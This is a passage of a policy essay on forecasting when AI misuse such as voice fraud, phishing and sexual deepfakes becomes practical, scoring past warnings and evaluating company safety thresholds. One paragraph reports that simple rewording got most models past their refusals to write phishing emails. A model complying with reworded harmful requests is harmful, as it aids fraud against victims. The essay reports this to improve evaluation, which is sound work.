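Open-weight releases can also make the price fall in steps. In August and September 2026, Mozilla found that one open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index and cost 30 percent of that model's list price. It also found that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model and cost 60 percent as much. These figures compare different models at one moment, so they don't show how long the price takes to halve. They suggest that a misuse too expensive with a closed model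 could become profitable soon after a similar open model appears.

Cheaper models matter only if the model is a large part of the cost. In the phishing calculation with a 10 percent click rate, free AI would have raised the sender's earnings only from $16.18 to $18.58 an hour.

### A hypothetical forecast

Suppose evaluators want to know when beginners will be able to imitate a colleague on a live video call. Every January and July, they test the best closed model in two-minute calls with consenting volunteers and count how often the volunteers believe the imitation. They set the threshold at 80 percent of calls. All the figures are invented.

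| Test | Imitations accepted | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10% | −2.20 |
| July 2025 | 18% | −1.52 |
| January 2026 | 33% | −0.71 |
| July 2026 | 50% | 0.00 |

The best-fitting straight line through the log-odds rises by 0.74 every six months and reaches 80 percent in June 2027. A line through the raw percentages would reach 80 percent in September. Adding four months for open-weight models to catch up and six for packaging moves the central estimate from June 2027 to April 2028.

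If the errors in the three parts are independent, with standard deviations of four months for the trend, two for the open-weight delay and four for packaging, the total has a standard deviation of √(4² + 2² + 4²), or six months. If the total is also normally distributed, the chance of a crossing is about 30 percent by the end of 2027 and 93 percent by the end of 2028.

The second figure is probably too high. The three errors may be correlated, for example if a shortage of computing power delays both new models and open releases. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be ten months, and the chances would be 37 and 81 percent. A normal distribution also doesn't suit packaging, which can take years longer than expected but can't take negative time. The forecast also has to allow for the possibility that nobody ever builds the product. A 10 percent chance of that would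 reduce the original 93 percent to 84.

### Combining the thresholds

Some misuse becomes a serious problem only after it is realistic, accessible and profitable. Suppose the chances of reaching these thresholds by a certain date are 80, 60 and 50 percent. If these events are independent, the chance of reaching all three is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 percent.

If the three thresholds are not independent, the chance of crossing all of them can be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. It can't exceed 50 percent because that is the chance of crossing the profitability threshold. It can be zero because the chances of missing each threshold are 20, 40 and 50 percent, which add up to 110 percent, so at least one miss could occur in every possible future.

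The true figure is probably above 24 percent, because the same improvements in AI models often help with all three thresholds. A forecaster can account for this by estimating each probability on the assumption that the earlier thresholds have been reached. If the chance of realism is 80 percent, the chance of access given realism is 70 percent, and the chance of profitability given both is 80 percent, then the chance of reaching all three is about 45 percent. These figures are consistent with the overall chances of 60 percent for access and 50 percent for profitability.

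Multiplying the probabilities is wrong if the misuse doesn't need all three thresholds, as with forged nudes. If any one of them were enough, the chance would be 96 percent if the thresholds were independent, and at least 80 percent however the thresholds were related. Deciding which thresholds a misuse needs can therefore change the forecast more than any new measurement.

### Forecasting by analogy: sexual video

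When there are too few test results to show a trend, a forecaster can look for an earlier technology that developed in a similar way. Kamachee and colleagues argue that AI video is repeating what happened with AI images after 2022, with a few open-weight models again accounting for most of the sexual material.

Researchers compared ten families of open-weight video models, using searches in October 2025. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of the search hits on three sexual Reddit forums but only 16 percent on three general ones. On Civitai it made up 94 percent of the sexual videos, but also 91 percent of the other videos, so it was the most popular model there regardless of content. The searches covered sexual content in general, and the researchers assume that the models used for it are a good guide to the models used to make such images of real people without consent.

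The IWF's counts are a test of the analogy. The IWF found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in its full data for 2025. *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), which the IWF released in January 2026, put the 2025 count at 3,440, an increase of 26,362 percent. That percentage is nearly meaningless because the 2024 count is so small. One more video that year would have lowered the increase by about 1,900 percentage points.

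Half-yearly figures help date the rise. The Japan Times reports 1,286 videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Unless the IWF later revised these numbers, it found 11 in the second half of 2024 and about 2,160 in the second half of 2025. The sharpest change therefore came around the start of 2025, and growth within that year was much slower.

This broadly fits the analogy, but the expected date depends on which video model counts as the equivalent of Stable Diffusion. Stable Video Diffusion came out in November 2023, about a year before the surge, while the first Wan 2.x model came out in February 2025, when the surge was starting or already under way. Kamachee and colleagues also searched for their data after most of the rise had happened. The analogy explains the surge fairly well, but it did not successfully forecast it.

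The number of still images has not risen steadily. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counted 8,029 AI images and videos together in 2025, only 14 percent more than the year before. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the still images at 4,586, which implies a fall of about a third from 2024. (The fall would be 40 percent from the 7,644 images in IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, which may use a wider definition.) The number then rose again, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

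Offenders may have moved from images to video in 2025 and then made more of both, or the IWF may have found different websites. The 1,286 videos were on only 210 webpages, so a few large collections could change the total a lot. A helpline for people worried about their own behaviour provides a separate check. The IWF reports that the number of callers who said they used AI to view or create such images doubled in a year. That is evidence of a real increase, though a far smaller one than the 260-fold rise in videos.

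### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A trend is of little use if models go from failure to success in a single generation. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They argued that no one could have predicted these gains from the small models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers.

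If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An evaluator who scores only finished tasks would see little change while the model's success rate on each step rises from 60 to 80 percent, and then a rapid rise. Scoring each step would show steady progress throughout.

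The jump is still real. A fraudster is paid only if the whole fraud works, so the score for the finished task is the one that matters to victims. Scoring the steps is useful because it gives early warning of the jump. But the choice of scoring method doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Du, Zeng and colleagues, reports tasks on which performance stayed near chance until a model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, even with smoother measures.

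Recent results include surprises on both an all-or-nothing task and a broad index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Losing one fight ends a run, so each run is scored all or nothing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's broad index, higher than expected from an earlier trend.

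A forecast should use success rates on both the individual steps and the finished task. If success on the steps is rising but the finished task still fails, the forecaster should expect success on the whole task to stay flat for a while and then rise steeply. If success on the steps isn't rising either, a sudden crossing is still possible, but there is less reason to expect one soon.

### Weak tests and later improvements

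A low score may mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. When Heiding and colleagues asked for a phishing email, most models refused, but a simple rewording got past most of the refusals. Testers who stopped at the first refusal would have recorded almost no ability in models whose emails persuaded about half the volunteers to click.

McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to report which version they tested, which safeguards were active, how they tried to get the best performance and how many times they ran the test. They also ask developers to predict near-term performance and to state which results would prove their conclusions wrong. A forecaster can use these details to separate progress in the models from progress in the testing. If testers worked much harder on the newest model than on earlier ones, the trend will look too steep. If they put little effort into any of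 them, the predicted date will be too late.

Models also improve after release, as Stable Diffusion did with DreamBooth. Evaluators can allow for this by retesting each open-weight model three and six months after release, using the best versions its users have made. Suppose users' changes typically raise the success rate from 50 to 65 percent. That adds about 0.62 to the log-odds, which would bring the crossing in the video-call example forward by five months.

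Finally, the test may not resemble real use of the tool. Laboratory tests of fakes can overstate how alert people are, while phishing tests on volunteers can overstate how easily people are fooled. Volunteers in the video-call test know they are in an experiment, so they may doubt a face that a busy accountant would accept. The real crossing might then come well before the forecast date.

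## Scoring earlier warnings

Researchers and officials have published warnings about AI misuse since at least 2018, so some are now old enough to check. A warning is a hit if attention to the misuse later jumped, and a false alarm if it didn't. A jump that nobody warned of is a miss. Cases with neither a warning nor a jump usually go unrecorded.

Five warnings are well known. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed misuses that were already possible or seemed plausible within five years. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) described what forged video and audio could do to individuals, elections and national security. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained why OpenAI had held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model. University College London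 brought together 31 people from universities, companies and government in February 2019 to rank possible AI-enabled crimes, and published the ranking in 2020. The World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation, which it linked to generative AI, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

| Warning | Period covered | What it warned of | What had happened by December 2026 |
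|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | About five years | Voice impersonation, automated spear phishing, fake videos of leaders | Cheap voice cloning arrived in January 2023; detailed personal phishing still seemed rare |
| Chesney and Citron, 2019 | None given | Sexual forgeries of private women, faked kidnappings, an election tipped by a fake | The first two happened; nobody has proved the third |
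| OpenAI, February 2019 | None given | Fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse | Little visible misuse of GPT-2; later models wrote about half of the spam in one 2025 study |
| University College London, 2020 | Up to 15 years | Audio and video impersonation ranked highest; tailored phishing and driverless cars used as weapons also in the top six | Voice fraud became a public concern; the period runs to 2034 |
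| World Economic Forum, January 2024 | Two years | Severe harm from misinformation, including harm to elections | No documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024 |

A warning can be hard to date. Chesney and Citron wrote their first draft in July 2018, but the published article cites events from 2019. A scorer should therefore use the later date for any prediction that is not in the draft.

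### Voice fraud and sexual images

The warnings about voice impersonation were the most clearly correct. Brundage and colleagues saw no obvious reason why synthetic voices could not become indistinguishable from real ones. Chesney and Citron expected fake audio or video to make false kidnapping claims more convincing, and the London group imagined criminals posing as people's children on video calls to elderly parents. All of them described the crime well, but none predicted the year or the number of victims. Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, and cheap voice cloning reached the public a month before that period ended. But the period only set the scope of their study, and they wrote that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts".

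Two of the groups largely missed sexual forgeries. Brundage and colleagues mentioned deepfake pornography only as an early sign that people would stop trusting video, and as an example of websites restricting a technique. The London ranking had no category for it. Its participants generally gave low ratings to crimes against individuals, such as AI-assisted stalking, because they thought these could not be carried out at scale.

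Chesney and Citron foresaw the problem and expected most victims to be women. They cited a user of the chat service Discord who had made a fake sex video of a girl from his high school from about 380 photographs. The case already showed the intent and one of the main obstacles, the number of photographs required. That number later fell to a handful and then to one, so tracking it would have given forecasters a useful leading indicator.

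### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four stages in 2019, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the largest in November. During that time, its staff monitored online forums where people had previously organized disinformation or harassment. Solaiman and colleagues report finding people who discussed misuse, but no direct misuse. These people seemed to have little technical understanding, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the interest to press coverage of the original announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea.

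For GPT-2 itself, this looks like a false alarm, although the staff could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals. Solaiman and colleagues' more useful prediction was about accessibility. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, which gave someone a reason to build an easier interface. They expected such an interface to let unskilled people misuse language models, but thought it hard to predict when that threshold would be crossed. ChatGPT, which provided such an interface, appeared three years later.

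Withholding a model also gives society less time than its developer may hope. Students published a model similar to GPT-2 before OpenAI had finished releasing the original. Stability AI at first offered Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Hits, misses and false alarms

This table scores the four earlier warnings by whether public or policy attention later jumped. It leaves out the World Economic Forum's ranking because attention to election deepfakes was already rising when the ranking appeared.

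| | Attention jumped | No clear jump in attention |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | Voice-clone fraud (Brundage and colleagues, Chesney and Citron, University College London); sexual forgeries of private individuals (Chesney and Citron); election deepfakes (Brundage and colleagues, Chesney and Citron, University College London) | AI-written phishing (Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI, University College London) |
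| Did not warn | Sexual forgeries of private individuals (Brundage and colleagues, University College London) | Almost no records |

The phishing entry shows that attention is an incomplete test of a warning. Criminals did start using language models to write phishing emails, as all three groups feared, but the public hardly noticed. Election deepfakes, by contrast, drew a great deal of attention from legislators, but the predicted harm has been hard to find. The warnings may have caused some of that attention, so a rise in attention after a warning doesn't prove that the people who gave it foresaw the harm.

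### Research attention and recorded harm

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, the computer scientist Raza (2026) argues that researchers spent nearly a decade preparing for the wrong threat. She collected 438 papers on deepfake detection from 2017 to 2025 and sorted them by keywords in their titles and abstracts. She set aside 49 that addressed no specific threat, such as surveys and work on watermarks, leaving 389.

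| Threat | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% |
| Synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images made by peers | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spread through private messaging | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all of the voice papers tested recordings rather than live phone calls. Raza also examined 13 widely used collections of test material. Ten contained manipulated faces and three combined audio with video, but none covered sexual images made by peers or live conditions.

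Raza cites other cases as evidence of harm: the surge in AI-generated abuse videos found by the Internet Watch Foundation, the Arup fraud and a crisis in South Korean schools. In August 2024, sexual deepfakes were circulating at more than 500 of them, mostly through encrypted group chats, and over 80 percent of identified suspects were minors. Raza reports thousands of victims, though the headline of one of her sources gives an education ministry count of 799 students and 31 teachers.

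Her financial evidence is weaker. She cites billions of dollars in losses from synthetic-media fraud and rapid growth in complaints about it to the FBI. But losses from all AI-related complaints to the FBI totaled $893 million in 2025. That was the first year the FBI recorded such complaints, so its data can't show how fast voice cloning has grown.

To get the 71 percent, Raza counted a paper as being about public figures if it relied mainly on one of ten standard face collections. But her list describes only two of the ten as showing public figures or celebrities, and three as showing actors. Much of this research is therefore about manipulated faces in general, and some of it might help private victims. Raza replies that nobody has shown that it does. She found no paper that trained a detector on a standard face collection and then tested it on peer-made sexual images, live calls or private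 messages.

No one checked a sample of Raza's keyword labels by hand, and the corpus has few papers from conferences on security or human-computer interaction, where work on sexual images is more likely to appear. But the imbalance is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error. Raza resolved ties in favour of the rarer categories, and she estimates that public-figure video would still make up about half of the papers if every low-confidence label were wrong.

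Counting detection papers may also be a poor way to measure concern for victims of fake sexual images, because they suffer even when everyone knows the images are fake. Raza accepts that victims mainly need ways to get the images removed, but argues that it could help to have software that recognizes them on a phone without sending them elsewhere. She would shift research toward such software, detection of cloned voices during phone calls, and tools for private messaging.

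### Why attention follows striking incidents

Raza argues that attention depends on how striking each incident is rather than how often they happen. One fake video of a head of state can lead to international news coverage, hearings and calls for research proposals, while thousands of smaller cases may appear only as a total in an annual report. Researchers then work on the topics that get funded, and journalists cover their papers because the story is already familiar.

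She gives two other reasons for the imbalance. A paper that uses a standard test is easier to compare with earlier work, and so easier to publish. Researchers can share videos of actors freely, but they can't share private sexual images, and collecting abuse images of children is illegal. These factors could produce much of the imbalance even if the press covered every harm in proportion to its size. To separate the explanations, someone would have to count news stories per incident, which Raza did not do.

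Her argument fits researchers better than legislators. American states were passing laws on sexual deepfakes by 2019, and regulators responded within weeks after Grok began altering photographs of women. Chesney and Citron's article, which Raza considers one source of the focus on public figures, also discussed private women at length. Researchers seem to have taken up its political scenarios more readily than the rest.

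### Did a deepfake decide an election?

Chesney and Citron predicted that fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". Their reasoning resembles the claim about thresholds, because they thought the obstacle had "much more to do with means than motive".

Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video changing the result of a national election in 2024, when the United States, India, Indonesia and Britain all voted. Fakes did circulate, including one that showed the dead Indonesian dictator Suharto as if he were alive. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the documented fakes, usually without detection software.

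She presents the World Economic Forum's ranking as part of the failed prediction, which is a little unfair. The Forum did attribute the growing concern largely to AI's potential to flood the world with false narratives, but the ranking covered misinformation of every kind. The policy institute IISD reports that the ranking came from a survey asking 1,490 experts how severe each risk was. Because the experts rated severity rather than probability, the ranking is better evidence of what worried them in early 2024 than of what they expected to happen.

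The closest counterexample to Raza's finding is an audio recording from Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake conversation spread in which the opposition leader Michal Šimečka and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Tens of thousands of people heard it, according to *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023). It came out during the legally required media silence before the vote. Chesney and Citron had described the danger of a fake released too late for the victim to disprove it. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's.

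The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) claimed that the fake had swung the result. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* also argues that the fake played a key role, by mobilizing disenchanted voters, but acknowledges that a lack of data made the analysis speculative. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) consider this account too simple. They argue that Slovak voters were already unusually susceptible to pro-Russian disinformation, and point to the politicians who spread the recording. One of them, the former justice minister Štefan Harabin, shared it with more than 10,000 followers.

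The recording's audience was also probably too small to decide the election. Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead of Šimečka's, or roughly 150,000 votes. If 50,000 people heard the recording and one in ten switched from Šimečka to Fico, the gap would have grown by only 10,000 votes. The true audience may have been larger, and a shift smaller than that gap can still affect which parties can form a coalition.

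Raza leaves the Slovakia case out of her main finding because it covers only video, the medium most detection research has addressed. That limit is reasonable for judging the research but not the original warnings, because Chesney and Citron wrote about audio as well as video. Slovakia should therefore count in their record as a near miss or an unproven hit. The New Hampshire robocall also used audio.

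### Three replies to Raza

One reply is that preparation prevented the harm. Raza points out that people, not detectors, caught the known fakes, and that the platforms' public reports don't describe detectors in use on the scale needed. She also asks for a record of fakes that detection suppressed. This is good evidence that detection software did not save the 2024 elections. But preparation also included new laws, platform rules and training for fact-checkers, and such a record would omit any fakes that the laws deterred people from making. A better test would compare similar places that did and didn't have such laws before 2024.

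Another is that proof of a changed result is too demanding a standard. Voters have many reasons for their choices, and no forensic test can show which votes a fake changed, so such proof would be nearly impossible even if a fake had decided a close election. A fake can also do harm without changing the winner, for example by humiliating a candidate or making voters doubt genuine recordings. Researchers could instead measure how many people saw a fake, how many believed it and whether their voting intentions changed, and compare the estimated effect with the margin of victory.

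Raza takes most seriously the reply that a warning is not a false alarm just because the harm comes late. She accepts that the 2028 elections may turn out differently, and does not want research on political deepfakes to stop. But she argues that a possible future harm doesn't justify neglecting larger present ones. This is persuasive advice about what research to fund next, but it doesn't settle whether the warning was wrong. A prediction that something will happen "sooner or later" can never be proven wrong, so it deserves little credit if it eventually comes true.

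### The warnings nobody remembers

Any list of famous warnings is biased, because people remember those that seem to have come true. Forgetting the false alarms makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. A misuse that nobody warned of and that never attracted attention may not have a name, so nobody can count how often forecasters were right not to warn.

Long lists of dangers also produce hits by luck. Suppose there are 100 possible misuses and attention later jumps for ten of them. A report that warns of 30 chosen at random will, on average, include three of the ten. People can then cite those three as successes, while the other 27 warnings go unnoticed.

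The London ranking also recorded what participants considered minor, including small burglary robots, fake reviews and forged art, so a scorer can check whether these stayed minor. A score for Brundage and colleagues should also count their less familiar scenarios, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a minister. A fairer study would collect every report on AI misuse from a fixed period, list every danger in each, and track all the dangers for the same number of years.

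### What a fair score needs

A forecast needs a date, a measure and a probability before anyone can score it fairly. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62 percent of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. The forecast has a date but no probability, because 62 percent is the share of respondents who expected the event, not how likely they thought it was. It also lacks a workable measure, since investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, simple automation or human labour.

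With all three elements, a scorer can use the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² across deadlines, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event had happened by the deadline and 0 if it had not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always gives 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose three people forecast when a certain misuse will cross a threshold, and it does so in mid-2026. The figures are invented.

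| Forecaster | By end of 2024 | By end of 2025 | By end of 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 90% | 95% | 98% | 0.57 |
| Sceptical | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Moderate | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.11 |

Scoring forecasts at several deadlines avoids treating a late arrival as simply a false alarm. The alarmed forecaster loses points for 2024 and 2025 but almost none for 2026.

The choice of deadlines still matters. The sceptic beats the alarmed forecaster on these three deadlines. But if both had also forecast for the ends of 2027 and 2028, with the sceptic staying at 5 percent and the alarmed forecaster giving 99 percent, the alarmed forecaster would win by 0.34 to 0.54. So the scorer has to fix the deadlines before the outcome is known and match them to the decisions that depend on the forecast. For example, a legislature that needs two years to pass a law should care most about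 forecasts for at least two years ahead.

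## Turning a forecast into an evaluation threshold

A forecast of a crossing is useful only if someone acts on it in time. An evaluation threshold commits a developer or regulator to a specific action if a model gets a specific result on a test. Whoever writes the threshold has to decide what it should prevent, what to measure, what to compare the result with, who will have access to the model, and what happens when a model reaches the threshold.

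### Harm or alarm

Preventing harm and preventing public alarm call for different thresholds. Criminals adopted AI for phishing with little public alarm. Election deepfakes alarmed legislators in 2024, although there was little proven harm. A company that cared only about alarm could move a tool for undressing people in photographs from public replies to a private app, where fewer people would notice the results, but this would not make the people in the photographs any safer. Thresholds should therefore be set to prevent harm. Forecasts of alarm are still useful to a legislature that wants a bill ready when the public takes an interest.

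### What to measure, and against which baseline

Testing what a model can do alone takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but a model with a high score may make little difference to criminals. Testing how much a model helps a novice, which evaluators call *uplift*, comes closer to measuring the accessibility threshold, but it requires volunteers to attempt the task with and without the model. Evaluators can also estimate expected harm, which lets them compare very different misuses but depends on many uncertain figures.

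*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's describes added harm. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's lower threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Suppose a framework blocks any model that would raise fraud by more than 25 percent compared with existing tools, including earlier models, and each of five successive models raises it by 20 percent. All five pass, but fraud rises to 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, times its original level. If the framework had instead compared every model with the tools available before the first, it would have blocked the second, which brings the total increase to 44 percent. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparing new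 models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

The argument for a moving baseline, called *marginal risk* reasoning, is that withholding a model protects nobody if a free one can already do the same thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows this reasoning on the grounds that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. But when it plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and get the risk report approved by its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

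A framework can use both baselines, the fixed one to show whether a danger exists and the moving one to show whether withholding this particular model would reduce it.

### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's policy, now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Google DeepMind wording below comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it.

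| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, lower threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Cyberattacks | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
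| Stated baseline | For novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 | For known biological threats, tools available in 2021 | For cyberattacks, no generative AI |

If a threshold uses words like "significant", "meaningful" or "severe", the company can decide for itself whether a model has crossed it. Jackson and colleagues criticize this vagueness, and also the practice of treating a threshold as a strict yes or no when the evidence supports only a probability.

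### What follows when a model reaches the threshold

Nobody is obliged to act on a threshold unless it comes with a stated consequence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model only if its abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay development and release if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close.

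*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, judges that being honest about such limits is better, on balance, than making commitments a company won't follow. That is fair, but a plan that depends on what competitors do gives outsiders less to rely on. OpenAI's framework has a different weakness. ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework generally doesn't say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

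Some recent decisions have been more cautious than the written rules. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced, without waiting for proof, that the company could not rule out that an unreleased model had reached its Critical level. In November, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so no published test result required the delay, and the public can't count on the same decision next time.

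When a model crosses the threshold, its developer can limit who uses it instead of imposing a ban. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for qualifying security professionals. Ordinary customers get models that block most cybersecurity work.

### Fraud, cloned voices and sexual images

None of the three companies has a threshold for voice cloning or sexual imagery. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and leaves other concerns to its societal research and its usage policy for customers. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harms and removed persuasion in 2025 because it did not meet that definition. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi replied that the company should track such risks long before they become problems.

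OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, but none specifically for fraud, cloned voices or sexual images.

Fraud is a partial exception in Meta's 2025 framework, which Jackson and colleagues report includes widespread economic damage from automated scams. The framework's example is a model that runs a long confidence trick from start to finish, including moving the money, for much less than the same services cost on the black market. This resembles a break-even threshold because it compares the price of the AI method with the price of the existing one.

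Companies have good reasons to leave most fraud and sexual imagery to usage policies. Delaying a model for months is a drastic response, and a company that did it for every kind of misuse would delay every model. Scams and forged images also happen often enough that a company hosting its model can detect them, suspend users and improve its filters. It can't learn from repeated cases this way if a weapon kills thousands the first time someone uses it.

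But a usage policy forbids conduct without specifying which test result should stop a release, and it has little effect on someone who downloads an open-weight model. Many small harms can also add up to a large one, and a harm is no less serious for its victim because it falls short of the framework's definition of catastrophe.

Companies should therefore set thresholds even for less severe misuse, and match the strength of the response to the severity. For image editing, a company could keep a feature private if half of a group of ordinary users can alter the clothing in an image of a consenting stranger within ten minutes, and release it only after showing that it refuses sexual requests. This would be much less disruptive than delaying a model, and it would have applied to Grok's feature before release.

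### Setting a threshold from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum for all companies, each of which could still set a stricter threshold. For misuse, they calculate

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the damage from each success. They divide an estimated $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals passwords or accounts, they assume 80 million attempts and $10,000 of damage per success. They put the chance of getting access at 40 percent and the chance of then profiting from it at 25 percent, so 10 percent of attempts succeed. The result is $80 billion a year without AI.

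They then assume that a very capable model, open to the public, adds 20 percent more attempts and that 12 percent of these succeed. The added harm is 16 million extra attempts × 0.12 × $10,000 per success, or $19.2 billion. The same calculation for all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion. About 73 percent of this comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and business email fraud, not from sophisticated intrusions. If this is even roughly right, ordinary fraud causes most of the added harm, but the cyber thresholds focus on advanced attacks.

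Next, they multiply the harm by a figure for access. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through a hosted service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
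| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted users varies by attacker because an amateur rarely passes an identity check, while a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate company. Anterola and colleagues compare the totals with $1 billion, a figure California's AI safety law uses to define a catastrophe. To keep the total below that figure, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to 1/67.9, or about 1.5 percent, of its level under public access. The comparison is only a rough guide because the law's figure refers to a single incident, while their totals cover a year of mostly small crimes.

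They chose most of these inputs themselves and adjusted the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. Their $10,000 per successful phishing attack is about nine times the average loss in phishing complaints to the FBI in 2025. Using the FBI's average would reduce phishing's share of the added harm from $19.2 billion to about $2.2 billion, although the larger figure also has to cover response and defence costs. On the other hand, applying the 12 percent success rate only to new attempts makes the estimate too low. If existing criminals also used the model, the added harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion.

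The conclusion about public access holds up against most of these objections. If total cybercrime damage is only $100 billion, the model still adds $13.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues also ignore AI's benefits to defenders, but even if these cancelled all the added high-volume crime, about $18 billion would remain. The estimate for vetted users is much weaker because it depends on multipliers that nobody has measured.

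For this reason, they base their proposed threshold on a test rather than on the dollar estimate. They look for a *key risk indicator*, meaning a test that closely reflects the real danger, that independent researchers have confirmed, and that current models have not yet mastered. For cyberattacks, they choose a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack within a fixed computing budget and a preset number of attempts. They find no comparable test for biological weapons and set no numerical threshold for them.

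The proposed threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid acting on a single lucky run. But with the method specified for calculating the interval, one success in any number of attempts meets this condition, so it adds no protection. Missing a dangerous model is the greater problem. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. Evaluators would need 59 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success.

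### A Bayesian network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues prefer a *Bayesian network* because it shows the uncertainty. This is a diagram in which each variable has several possible states, and arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. Their phishing example includes how well an AI model writes and how well an email filter works, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Test results, crime statistics and expert opinion can supply the probabilities, and new evidence about one variable updates the rest.

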